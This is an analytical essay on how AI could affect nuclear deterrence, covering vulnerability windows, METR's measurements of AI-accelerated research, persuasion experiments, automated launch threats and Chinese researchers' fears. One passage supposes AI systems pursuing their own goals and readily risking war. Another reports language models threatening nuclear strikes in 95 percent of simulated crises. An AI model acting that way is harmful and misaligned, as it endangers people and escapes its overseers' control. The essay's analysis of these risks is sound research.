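A window of vulnerability is a period in which one side has a new capability and the other has not yet fielded its countermeasure. Suppose the leader starts work on the capability and takes *F* months to field it. The rival notices after *N* months, counted from the same starting point, and needs another *R* months to respond. The window then lasts

*W* = *N* + *R* − *F*.

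If the answer is zero or negative, the countermeasure is ready in time and no window opens. All the numbers in the table are invented. The first two rows are the basic cases, and each of the other rows changes one number.

| Case | Leader fields it (*F*) | Rival notices (*N*) | Rival then needs (*R*) | Window (*W*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret data-analysis software | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
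| Visible interceptor fleet | 60 months | 6 months | 24 months | None |
| Software that needs 18 more months of testing | 24 months | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| Software that the rival can counter in 2 months | 6 months | 12 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| Interceptor fleet built in half the time | 30 months | 6 months | 24 months | None |

Sam Winter-Levy drew the same contrast between software and hardware in his 80,000 Hours interview. A state might suddenly get much better at analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, and its rivals might not know, but they would almost certainly notice an ocean full of new sensors or a huge missile defence system.

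In the software case, the window exists mostly because the rival is slow. Fielding the software instantly would lengthen the leader's window only from 24 months to 30, while keeping it secret for an extra year would add 12 months. Past a certain point, then, secrecy helps the leader more than faster AI does.

Testing could use up much of the window. Winter-Levy expects armed forces to take far longer to test a new system, rewrite their doctrine and change their procedures than the AI takes to improve. He gives no figure and thinks the delay would vary greatly between states and leaders. An extra 18 months would shrink the window to six months, as the third row shows.

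An attacker that needs several new capabilities has a harder problem, because they must all work at the same time. Suppose it needs both the software and the interceptors. The software works from month 6 until the rival counters it in month 30, but the interceptors aren't ready until month 60. The attacker could delay the software until the interceptor fleet was nearly complete, but by then the rival would have had years to prepare for an attack it could foresee.

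The model also leaves out precautions. A navy that already varies its patrol routes and uses decoys may have countered the software before it exists. The leader also can't be sure when its advantage has ended. A rival that discovered the software might quietly change how it hides its launchers while faking the signs the software uses to find them.

Governments would also differ in how readily they used a window. A comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that AI systems could survive a nuclear war through scattered backups. The author replies that authoritarian governments and AI systems pursuing their own goals would be less troubled by immediate losses, so they would need a smaller lead before striking. They might therefore act in a window that a democracy would consider too short or too risky.

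### A century of research in ten years

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, offers a thought experiment about how fast research could outpace military planning. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, scientists would have made a century's worth of progress, reaching a level otherwise expected around 2130.

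The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines, the last of which would retire in about 2080. In this scenario, before that submarine first deploys, the science of finding submarines will already be fifty years beyond the level expected for 2080. A navy can change a submarine's tactics and some of its equipment, but it can't redesign the hull every few years.

Pruet and colleagues present this tenfold speedup as an illustration and do not predict whether or when it will happen. They quote the chief executive of Microsoft, who is aiming for a similar speed and wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who warn that AI could slow science down by helping researchers make good predictions from wrong theories. Pruet and colleagues find very few measurements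 of AI's effect on science, so the tenfold figure is still a supposition.

Even if AI made research much faster, deployment would not speed up equally. Suppose a new sensor network needs ten years of research and eight years of construction and installation. Research at ten times the speed would cut the total from 18 years to nine, so the navy would get its network only twice as fast. Some of the research would also require trials at sea, which faster thinking would not shorten. Even a century of progress would not stop magnetic signals from fading with distance.

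The example is most worrying when a discovery needs little construction before it can be used. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will make important discoveries inside a data centre, where outsiders can observe very little. A new way of interpreting existing sonar recordings could be one. The research would be fast and, as with the secret software in the table, the result could be fielded quickly and the rival would learn of it late.

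### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Aschenbrenner's shortest timescale requires AI to accelerate AI research. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks in late 2026 studying whether AI was doing so at Anthropic. It found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

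That figure is much less certain than it sounds. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and fall to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

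People still direct the research. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding.

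Some forecasters expect the remaining human role to disappear soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By then, roughly, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. The group published five days after METR's report and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted these would change the main conclusion.

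Other evidence points to slower progress outside the benchmarks. METR also measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they take a person. In its original results, this length doubled about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 180-fold in the 30 months the rival needs in the software example. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter task lengths. The length of real research tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than expected from such trends.

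*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models kept improving on tasks where software can check the answer, but were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff did not consider any of the tests useful.

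This weakness matters for a disarming strike because nobody can check in advance whether an AI has found every submarine. The attacker would have to trust the AI on the kind of question where progress is slowest and hardest to measure. Success at finding software flaws is easier to check, since a program either breaks in or doesn't. Rapid progress is therefore more likely to give an attacker a temporary advantage in hacking than in the search for hidden weapons.

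None of these measurements shows how much AI can speed up weapons development. AI researchers work mostly on computers and can test a new idea in hours or days, whereas missile engineers have to build and launch hardware. Pimpale allows three to five years for building an interceptor fleet, even with a large AI lead. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027 and construction began that year, the fleet would be ready between 2030 and 2032. A rival that noticed early would have most of that time to build faster-burning missiles or anti-satellite weapons.

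### How far ahead is the leader?

A lead in AI can grow even if the rival never stops improving. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and doubles its pace while the rival continues at the old one. After one year the leader is 18 months ahead, measured at the old pace, and after two years it is 30 months ahead. If the rival instead works at one and a half times the old pace, the lead after two years is 18 months. Amadori and colleagues describe a stronger version of this argument, in which each improvement makes the next one faster, so even a small lead eventually becomes impossible to close.

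To stay ahead of a rival's countermeasures, the leader would have to keep its methods secret. Aschenbrenner, who predicts that even a short lead could be decisive, also warns that China could steal the key algorithms or a finished model from poorly protected American companies. He wrote that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, but that China could catch up through theft and by building data centres and power stations faster. A stolen model could help the rival design countermeasures almost as quickly as the leader designed weapons, though the rival would still have to build any new submarines or missiles.

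Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that only a few countries produce the most advanced models, although many groups are not far behind. They think the gap will depend on how much computing power it takes to reach the important thresholds. If it takes far more than anyone has yet invested, only the United States and perhaps China will reach them. If it takes little, many states could use powerful AI to protect their arsenals, but small groups might also use it to develop dangerous weapons.

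Comparisons of public models can understate the leader's advantage. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose when METR counted them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that someone looking only at public models could still claim that the general rate of progress had not changed. A foreign government relying on public releases might therefore notice the acceleration months late.

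Even people with inside access may disagree about what they see. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but calls it "plausible" that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If reviewers with internal data can't be sure whether that threshold was crossed, a rival's intelligence service would struggle to know when its warning time had begun.

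Disclosing that progress has accelerated, however, gives rivals some warning even without the details. McCandlish defends Anthropic's redactions partly by arguing that the details could show others how to go faster. Pruet and colleagues write that a state is less likely to take drastic action first if it believes it has time to respond.

### China, Russia and the smaller nuclear powers

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States could probably not overcome China's deterrent even if it won the race to human-level AI. China has fewer warheads than Russia, but it could use its own AI industry to automate its factories, develop new weapons and protect its leaders from persuasion by American AI. American leaders would remain too unsure of success to strike, and China could use the delay to better protect its arsenal. The essay predicts that this cycle will continue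 until new technology arrives more slowly.

In the timing model, China's AI would shorten both the time China needs to notice a threat and the time it needs to respond. If it halved both in the software case, the window would fall from 24 months to nine. But China might still be vulnerable early on, while its arsenal is small and before its AI has improved its defences. The essay assesses whether China could keep up over many rounds, but that ability would be of little help if China lost the first.

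The essay argues that Russia is more vulnerable in the long run, despite its large and varied arsenal, because it has almost no ability to compete in AI. It predicts that American and Chinese growth will leave Russia's economy and armed forces obsolete unless another country provides computing power and advanced models. It cites the Soviet collapse as proof that a nuclear superpower can fall without military defeat. That example is better evidence about political survival than about invasion, because Russia kept the arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and no army used the collapse to conquer it.

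According to the essay, the smaller nuclear powers are the easiest to overcome, because their arsenals are smaller and less varied and most depend more on other countries. North Korea, for example, relies on China for coal and food. But these powers differ too much to be judged as a group. Britain and France keep missile submarines at sea and have a powerful ally, while North Korea relies mainly on land-based missiles. Britain could lose its deterrent if an attacker found one submarine on patrol and destroyed the rest in port. To disarm North Korea, an attacker would have to find many launchers in a small country.

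### Is a nuclear state without AI only buying time?

The essay concludes that a nuclear-armed state without AI is only buying time, which is more convincing over several decades than over several years. Submarines wear out, missiles need replacing, and a state that can only copy its old designs would face sensors that keep improving. By the time it learned how one system worked, the state leading in AI might have built a newer one.

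But many countermeasures don't require advanced AI, and some, such as a roof over a road, may keep working against a far more advanced opponent. The conclusion also assumes that the attacker's progress continues long enough to overcome every countermeasure. If sensors approached their physical limits first, a state that had survived until then could be safe for much longer.

A desperate state could also change what it threatens. The essay mentions a huge bomb that a state could set off at home, designed to spread radioactive contamination. Goldstein and Salib imagine a hidden stockpile large enough to damage the world's climate. Missile defences would be useless against such weapons because the weapons don't need to fly anywhere. But the state would still have to hide and control them, and nobody would believe it would ruin its own country unless its survival were at stake.

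According to the essay, an attacker probably could not be confident enough of destroying a nuclear arsenal through a first strike alone. Its prediction for states without AI therefore depends on a combination of several kinds of attack and on slow economic decline. The prediction has no date, so a state that survived for thirty years would not disprove it.

A state also doesn't have to develop AI itself to use it. It could buy protective software, run an openly available model or get help from an ally, as the essay allows for Russia and China. The AI might find flaws in the state's command network or design better decoys. But the deterrent would then depend partly on a foreign supplier, which could withhold updates in a crisis or leave a hidden flaw to exploit.

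## What does AI add if the nuclear deterrent holds?

If every attack on submarines, launchers and command networks falls short, each major nuclear power keeps its second strike. Goldstein and Salib argue that the losers of the AI race could then still destroy the winner's cities, so the winner would not "rule the world" as people often assume it would.

If the deterrent holds, the winner could not safely take a nuclear rival's core territory or overthrow its government. But the rival could still lose its allies, trade or influence, because it could not plausibly threaten nuclear war over most of those. States without nuclear weapons would not necessarily be safe either. The nine nuclear-armed states contain a little under half of the world's people, and everyone else would have to rely on their own armies or on an ally's promise to defend them.

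Goldstein and Salib think an AI superpower could start proxy wars with impunity even if the nuclear deterrent holds. This might greatly increase the amount of war in the world without much increasing the risk of all-out nuclear war. The value of an AI lead would then depend on how much the leading state could do without provoking a nuclear response.

### Economic growth

AI could make an economy grow faster by doing work that now needs people, including building more factories. Differences in growth compound. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 10 percent a year while the other grows by 2 percent, the first is about 4.5 times as large after 20 years. If the faster-growing country still spent 3 percent of its output on its armed forces, the slower one would have to spend almost 14 percent to match it.

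*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a much faster scenario, in which the United States and China fill their interiors with factories that build more factories. Russia's oil and gas would then give it little influence. Nobody has observed growth of this kind. The best recent measurement of acceleration, METR's study of Anthropic, covers one company's AI research and provides little evidence of how fast a national economy could grow.

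A state cannot credibly threaten nuclear war to stop a rival's economy from growing. Growth involves no single act that the threat could forbid, and a government that started a nuclear war to avoid falling behind economically would lose far more than it was trying to save. The richer state could also cut off trade or buy the loyalty of the poorer state's allies, and a nuclear threat against either move would be hardly more credible.

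### Cheap drones and conventional war

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) examines how AI may change four contests in conventional war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. The study offers a framework and preliminary predictions.

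A larger force can defeat a smaller one with better aircraft. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives an example in which 300 autonomous fighters meet 950 cheaper drones, and each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. Under Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War era, a force's strength is the quality of each aircraft multiplied by the square of the number of aircraft. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire across more targets. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

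So three times the numbers makes up for nine times the quality, and the cheap force is the better buy if an expensive aircraft costs more than three times as much as a cheap one. RAND estimates that a Chinese J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, the 950 drones would cost about a third less than the 300 fighters. But the square law applies only if all the aircraft can fight at once. If they fought one-on-one, the cheap side would need nine times the numbers and would spend almost twice as much as its opponent.

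Cheap drones help whoever can build the most of them, which may not be the state with the best AI. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) suggests that drones could let the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces. A smaller country could use them against the United States in the same way. A state with the best AI would be much harder to match if that AI also ran its factories, because it would have more drones as well as better ones.

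RAND's other conclusions also suggest limits to what an AI lead would add on the battlefield. RAND expects AI to help forces hide as well as find each other, largely for the reasons Edward Geist gives, so an army with far better sensors could still waste its missiles on decoys. It doubts that one brilliant AI general could run a whole war from headquarters, because units at the front know things that headquarters doesn't. According to ScienceBlog, the study concludes that the advantage might go to the side that reorganises its forces best rather than the one with the cleverest algorithms.

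Armed forces already use AI to plan large air campaigns. The American military struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), and AI tools helped it combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. This is good evidence that AI can help an air force manage a long list of targets, but it doesn't show how much AI changed the outcome. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the United States did not have to worry about a nuclear response.

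As in past wars, a nuclear threat would be believable against an army advancing on the capital, but much less so against one that takes a disputed island or defeats a friendly government abroad. If both sides have a secure second strike, that may even encourage such limited wars, because each side expects the other to avoid nuclear escalation (the stability-instability paradox).

### Cyberattacks on civilian life

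A state could also use AI to attack a rival's power stations, banks, water supply or factories. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests automated attacks on industry and military research, each of which the attacker could deny. If these attacks cut the victim's growth from 2 percent to 1.5 percent a year, its economy after 20 years would be about 9 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been, even though no single attack would have been worth going to war over.

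The evidence that AI can do this is mixed. Claude Mythos Preview took over one simulated company network but never reached the industrial control equipment in another, the kind most power stations and waterworks depend on. RAND expects AI to help the defence in the long run, because software that AI has written or checked could contain far fewer flaws. The exception is the defender's own AI, because an attacker that took it over would also control the network it guards.

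*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) mentions a common scholarly view that nuclear retaliation for a major cyberattack would normally be irrational, so a threat of it isn't credible. This seems right for an attack that shuts banks for a day, especially if the victim can't prove who did it. It is less clear for a winter blackout that kills tens of thousands of people. An attacker trying only to shut banks would have to limit its malicious software well enough to avoid causing such a blackout.

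### Persuasion

AI might also help a state influence what people in a rival country believe, and the experimental evidence on this is unusually good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a human or an AI. Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

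The table gives the average change in agreement, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

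All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics. After they spent eight hours training with the AI that had beaten them, it still led by 4.1 points. It lost this lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. Normally it sent about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under those limits.

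In the fourth experiment, each participant received £1 and could give some of it to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the first three experiments. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The conversations about Save the Children had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

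An effect of 1.9 points could still matter in a close election, although the points measure agreement with a policy rather than share of the vote. A state could also repeat the conversations. At the study's median of 14 minutes each, one conversation with each of 50 million voters would take about 5,800 people working full-time for a year, whereas an AI could hold thousands of conversations at once. Getting voters to take part would be much harder than holding the conversations, since the people in the experiments were paid volunteers. Democracies are probably more exposed, because governments that already block foreign websites could keep most of their citizens away from a foreign chatbot.

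Persuading a few leaders might matter more than persuading millions of voters. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that superhuman AI would be very effective at persuading a leader who has no AI advice, but that AI advisers would protect leaders from being manipulated at will, partly because the advisers would have the advantage of arguing for the truth. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues cast some doubt on this advantage. Participants mostly failed to notice false claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. But a leader has time to check what he hears, and his officials can lose their jobs for misleading him.

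A nuclear-armed state could hardly ever make a believable nuclear threat in response to persuasion, because persuasion takes no territory and looks much like ordinary politics. The greater danger may be that persuasion weakens the state's nuclear threat. If a rival convinced the state's leaders that an ally wasn't worth defending, they would be unwilling to use their missiles for that ally, even though the missiles still worked.

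### Protecting the owner's own deterrent

AI could help a state find flaws in a command network, design decoys, and check warnings of an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz list faster processing of early-warning data among the arguments for automation, but add that this speed matters less when the enemy's arsenal is small and there is less data to process.

For a state with hundreds of well-hidden warheads, this would make a strong deterrent only slightly stronger, but it might still make a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who trust their submarines to survive don't have to fire on the first warning. A rival could hardly threaten nuclear war to prevent such improvements, since it might not know about them, and carrying out the threat would start the war it feared.

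### One small demand after another

A state with all these advantages could try to use them gradually, by making a series of demands that are each too small to justify nuclear use and relying on its economic and conventional strength to win each one. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the example of the United States pressing for Taiwan's independence from China. The United States would build up overwhelming conventional forces over several years, while its propaganda persuaded China's elite that a war over the island would end in humiliating defeat.

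A series of small demands can work because each time the defender must choose between giving up something small and using nuclear weapons. In the earlier illustration, a defender that used nuclear weapons would lose 50 units and save what was under attack half the time, so using them made sense only for stakes above 100 units. A defender that considers one-unit demands separately will never find one large enough to justify nuclear use. If it expects 150 of them, the total stake is above 100 units, and it may decide to resist the first.

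The attacker doesn't know which kind of defender it faces. Suppose each demand carries a 1 percent risk of nuclear war. The total risk is 18 percent after 20 demands and about 40 percent after 50. If the attacker gains one unit from each demand and would lose a thousand in a nuclear war, a demand is worth making only when its risk is below 0.1 percent. Even at 0.1 percent each, 50 demands would carry a total risk of about 5 percent.

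No attacker could measure the risk that precisely. A defender that has accepted 20 demands might still have a 14 percent chance of fighting over the next one, because at that level of risk it would accept 20 in a row about one time in twenty. The defender also has a reason to exaggerate how easily it would use nuclear weapons. Its leaders may not know their own limit until they reach it, and a new leader may have a different one.

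According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the attacker's AI would therefore have to simulate or manipulate the rival's decisions accurately. Schwartz and Horowitz note that very little real data on nuclear war exists to train an AI. An AI might learn a lot about a leader from his speeches and intercepted calls, but it would have no past nuclear decisions of his to test its predictions against.

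In a comment, the essay's author suggests that once machines do most of the work, a government may need its citizens less and become more willing to risk their lives in a confrontation. Such a state could win concessions from a more careful rival even if each could destroy the other.

Gradual pressure is therefore best suited to winning a rival's allies, trade and outlying territory. It becomes more dangerous as the demands come closer to threatening the regime's survival.

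### Rich states that lost and a superpower that collapsed

North Korea, the usual example of a poor state that much richer ones can't coerce, had already resisted them for more than fifty years when it first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. During that time it had an alliance with China and enough artillery within range of Seoul to make any war terrible. Its nuclear weapons have probably made it safer, but they can't explain most of its record of resisting coercion, and they haven't made it rich or influential.

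The United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan even though it was far richer than its opponents and they had no nuclear weapons. These wars count against Goldstein and Salib's claim that the side with stronger conventional forces can generally expect to win a proxy war. North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese help, and it cared more about the outcome than the Americans did. The Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan in the 1980s for similar reasons.

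AI might remove some of the causes of those defeats. About 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam, and an army of robots could have fought on without such losses. But American-backed governments collapsed in Saigon in 1975 and in Kabul in 2021, largely because too few of their own people would fight for them. Better weapons don't solve that problem, and AI's persuasive effects fade quickly, which suggests that propaganda alone wouldn't solve it either.

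The Soviet collapse shows how much a state can lose while its deterrent still works. In 1991 the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and nobody had invaded it. It had already lost its allies in Eastern Europe, and that year it broke into fifteen states, leaving Russia with about half of the Soviet population. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* attributes the collapse partly to an arms race that the richer United States could afford more easily. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet armed forces took about 15 percent of national output in the 1980s, compared with roughly 6 percent in the United States.

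Historians still argue about how much the arms race contributed to the Soviet collapse, compared with a failing planned economy, lower oil prices, nationalism and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. But most of the pressure came from inside the country, and Soviet leaders could not have relieved it by threatening Washington. A state that nuclear deterrence protects from invasion can still decline. A rival with a large AI lead might bring about a similar decline faster, but the Soviet example can't show how reliably a rival's pressure would do this, because so many other things went wrong at once.

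### Threats that a machine would carry out

AI might also make nuclear threats more useful. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that when a state's survival isn't at stake, its leader could make a nuclear threat easier to believe by handing the decision to a computer that would launch even if that were suicidal. They compare this to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

They tested the idea with an imaginary crisis set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch, while in the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically when its sensors detected a NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

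The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 British citizens. Those who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher on average than the others did, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed attacking the Russian troops, compared with 10.9 percent of the others. Between 42 and 47 percent of each group still supported an attack.

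A second experiment, with about 1,060 citizens, left out the sentence about who would make the final decision. The automated threat was again more believable, but its effect on support for an attack was too small to rule out chance.

In October 2024, 117 members of the British parliament read both versions in random order. They were about nine points less likely to support an attack when the threat was automated. Yet they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, and they didn't think the automated system was significantly more prone to accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimate for a machine, which nobody can bargain with. The politicians may also have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters when the threat was automated.

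These results are suggestive, though Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects "meaningful but modest". The hardest part of the strategy, convincing an enemy that the system is switched on, was not tested. The participants knew that it was on, whereas a real government would have to take an enemy's word for it or rely on its own spies. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state would be tempted to bluff, since it could then get the benefit without the danger.

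AI is not essential to the strategy either. A simple computer program could launch missiles when its sensors detected an attack, and the Soviet Union built its partly automatic Perimeter system decades ago. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, recent AI makes a claim to have automated the launch decision sound more technically realistic.

The risks of automating nuclear launch would be much larger than the likely gain. Suppose automation made an opponent nine percentage points more likely to give up something worth one unit, for an average gain of 0.09 units. If a nuclear war would do 1,000 units of harm, an extra risk of accidental launch of about 1 in 11,000 would cancel that gain. Nobody could show that a launch system was that safe. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automatic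 system would have no officer to make that judgment, and a hacker might be able to trigger it.

A system that used a language model might bring further dangers. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played out nuclear crises and threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of the scenarios. Threatening a strike in a war game is different from launching a real one, but the result still counts against giving such a model more control.

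Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders would refuse to take this step. Leaders would be most tempted if they feared that a stronger enemy could kill them before they gave the order, or if they were losing a conventional war. An enemy's lead in AI could put the leaders of a nuclear-armed state in either position.

### Who gains most?

The benefit of AI depends heavily on the nuclear arsenal a state already has. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of being conquered each year is 0.01 percent for a state with a large, well-hidden arsenal, 0.1 percent for one with a small arsenal, and 1 percent for one with no nuclear weapons. If AI halved each risk, the risk to the state without nuclear weapons would fall by 0.5 percentage points, a hundred times the reduction for the state with the large arsenal.

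For the United States or Russia, almost all the gain from AI would be in power abroad. AI could help either of them win proxy wars, protect or win over allies, outspend rivals and defend distant territory that its nuclear weapons don't protect well. The gain could be very large, depending on how much the government wants these things.

A state with a small arsenal could gain more safety at home. If Britain has one missile submarine on patrol, an AI that stops an enemy from learning the submarine's route protects most of the country's deterrent. Pakistan might use cheap drones to resist limited Indian attacks, and so rely less on threatening to use short-range nuclear missiles. The benefit would be smaller if the rival's AI also improved, and a state whose rival stayed ahead could end up less safe than before.

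AI could add the most to the security of a state without nuclear weapons. Cheap drones and better cyber defences could make such a state much harder to invade. But if a stronger neighbour had better AI and more factories, and no nuclear-armed ally came to help, the neighbour could conquer it without risking nuclear retaliation.

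## How do rivals react to the prospect of an AI advantage?

A state that builds powerful AI for its own protection can end up less safe, because a rival that fears for its nuclear deterrent may build more weapons, prepare to fire them sooner or attack the AI project. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one side's precautions look to the other like preparations for attack.

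In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, James Fearon argues that AGI won't make a disarming strike reliable, because nobody could test one and the defender has too many ways to respond. Karl Mueller replies in effect that this may not matter. Leaders act on what they believe, so fear of such a strike could provoke a preventive attack even if the strike isn't feasible.

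Suppose a government values its independence at 1,000 units and sees a 5 percent chance that a rival's AI will end it, an expected loss of 50. Building more missiles would be worthwhile if it halved that chance and used resources worth only 5 units. Bombing the rival's data centres might also halve the chance, reducing the expected loss by 25, but a 3 percent risk of losing everything in a nuclear war would add 30. If the government instead saw a 10 percent chance of losing its independence to the AI, bombing would reduce the expected loss by 50 and start to look worthwhile. These figures are invented, but the calculation depends only on what the government believes, so the government could favour bombing even if the AI it fears would never exist.

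### What Chinese researchers fear

The best public evidence that rivals fear an AI advantage comes from China. On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published an investigation by Chris Buckley, who reviewed more than 100 recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers. Many of the researchers worry that American AI could find and destroy China's missiles before China could use them.

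Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China fears an attack as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move. According to *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing said China has to consider whether the United States might, in an extreme case, combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken China's retaliation.

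The most quoted finding comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing, who wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the American nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less", as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) translates it. The 90 seconds is a hypothetical American decision time, though Al Bayan presents it as a limit on how long Beijing would have to decide. A faster American decision would not shorten the missiles' flight time.

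A faster decision process could still put mobile launchers at more risk. Suppose a satellite loses sight of a launcher driving at 40 km/h, and an American missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If the president first takes 15 minutes to decide, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres when the missile arrives. With a 90-second decision, the area shrinks to about 1,400 square kilometres. This helps the attacker, but covering the smaller area would still take about 49 warheads if each destroys launchers within 3 kilometres. In a planned surprise attack, the president would have decided long before, so the faster process would help even less.

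The Chinese studies show that some researchers fear AI could find the missiles, but they don't show that it already can. La Nouvelle Tribune points out that the investigation includes no official statement from Beijing. Researchers may also exaggerate a threat to win funding for countering it. Not all of them want China to copy the Americans. Two Chinese military institutes warned this year that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*.

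### Is AI driving China's nuclear build-up?

China's arsenal is growing, from about 620 warheads now to an expected 1,000 by 2030. It is still far smaller than the total military stockpiles of the United States and Russia, which Clubic puts at about 3,700 and 4,400 warheads. American intelligence believes that China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases, according to Liang (2026) of the Arms Control Association. In July 2026, China also test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine.

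The cause of China's nuclear build-up is much less certain. Do Rzeczy's *Chiny budują swój arsenał nuklearny. W tle wojna na Ukrainie* relays a 2024 New York Times report on Xi Jinping's closed-door speeches. Less than three weeks after he took power in 2012, Xi told the generals in charge of the arsenal to prepare for a possible nuclear confrontation with a powerful opponent. The report attributed the build-up to both anxiety and ambition. By 2024 the arsenal had doubled to about 500 warheads, and some Chinese strategists had come to see nuclear weapons as a way to intimidate opponents as well as a means of defence.

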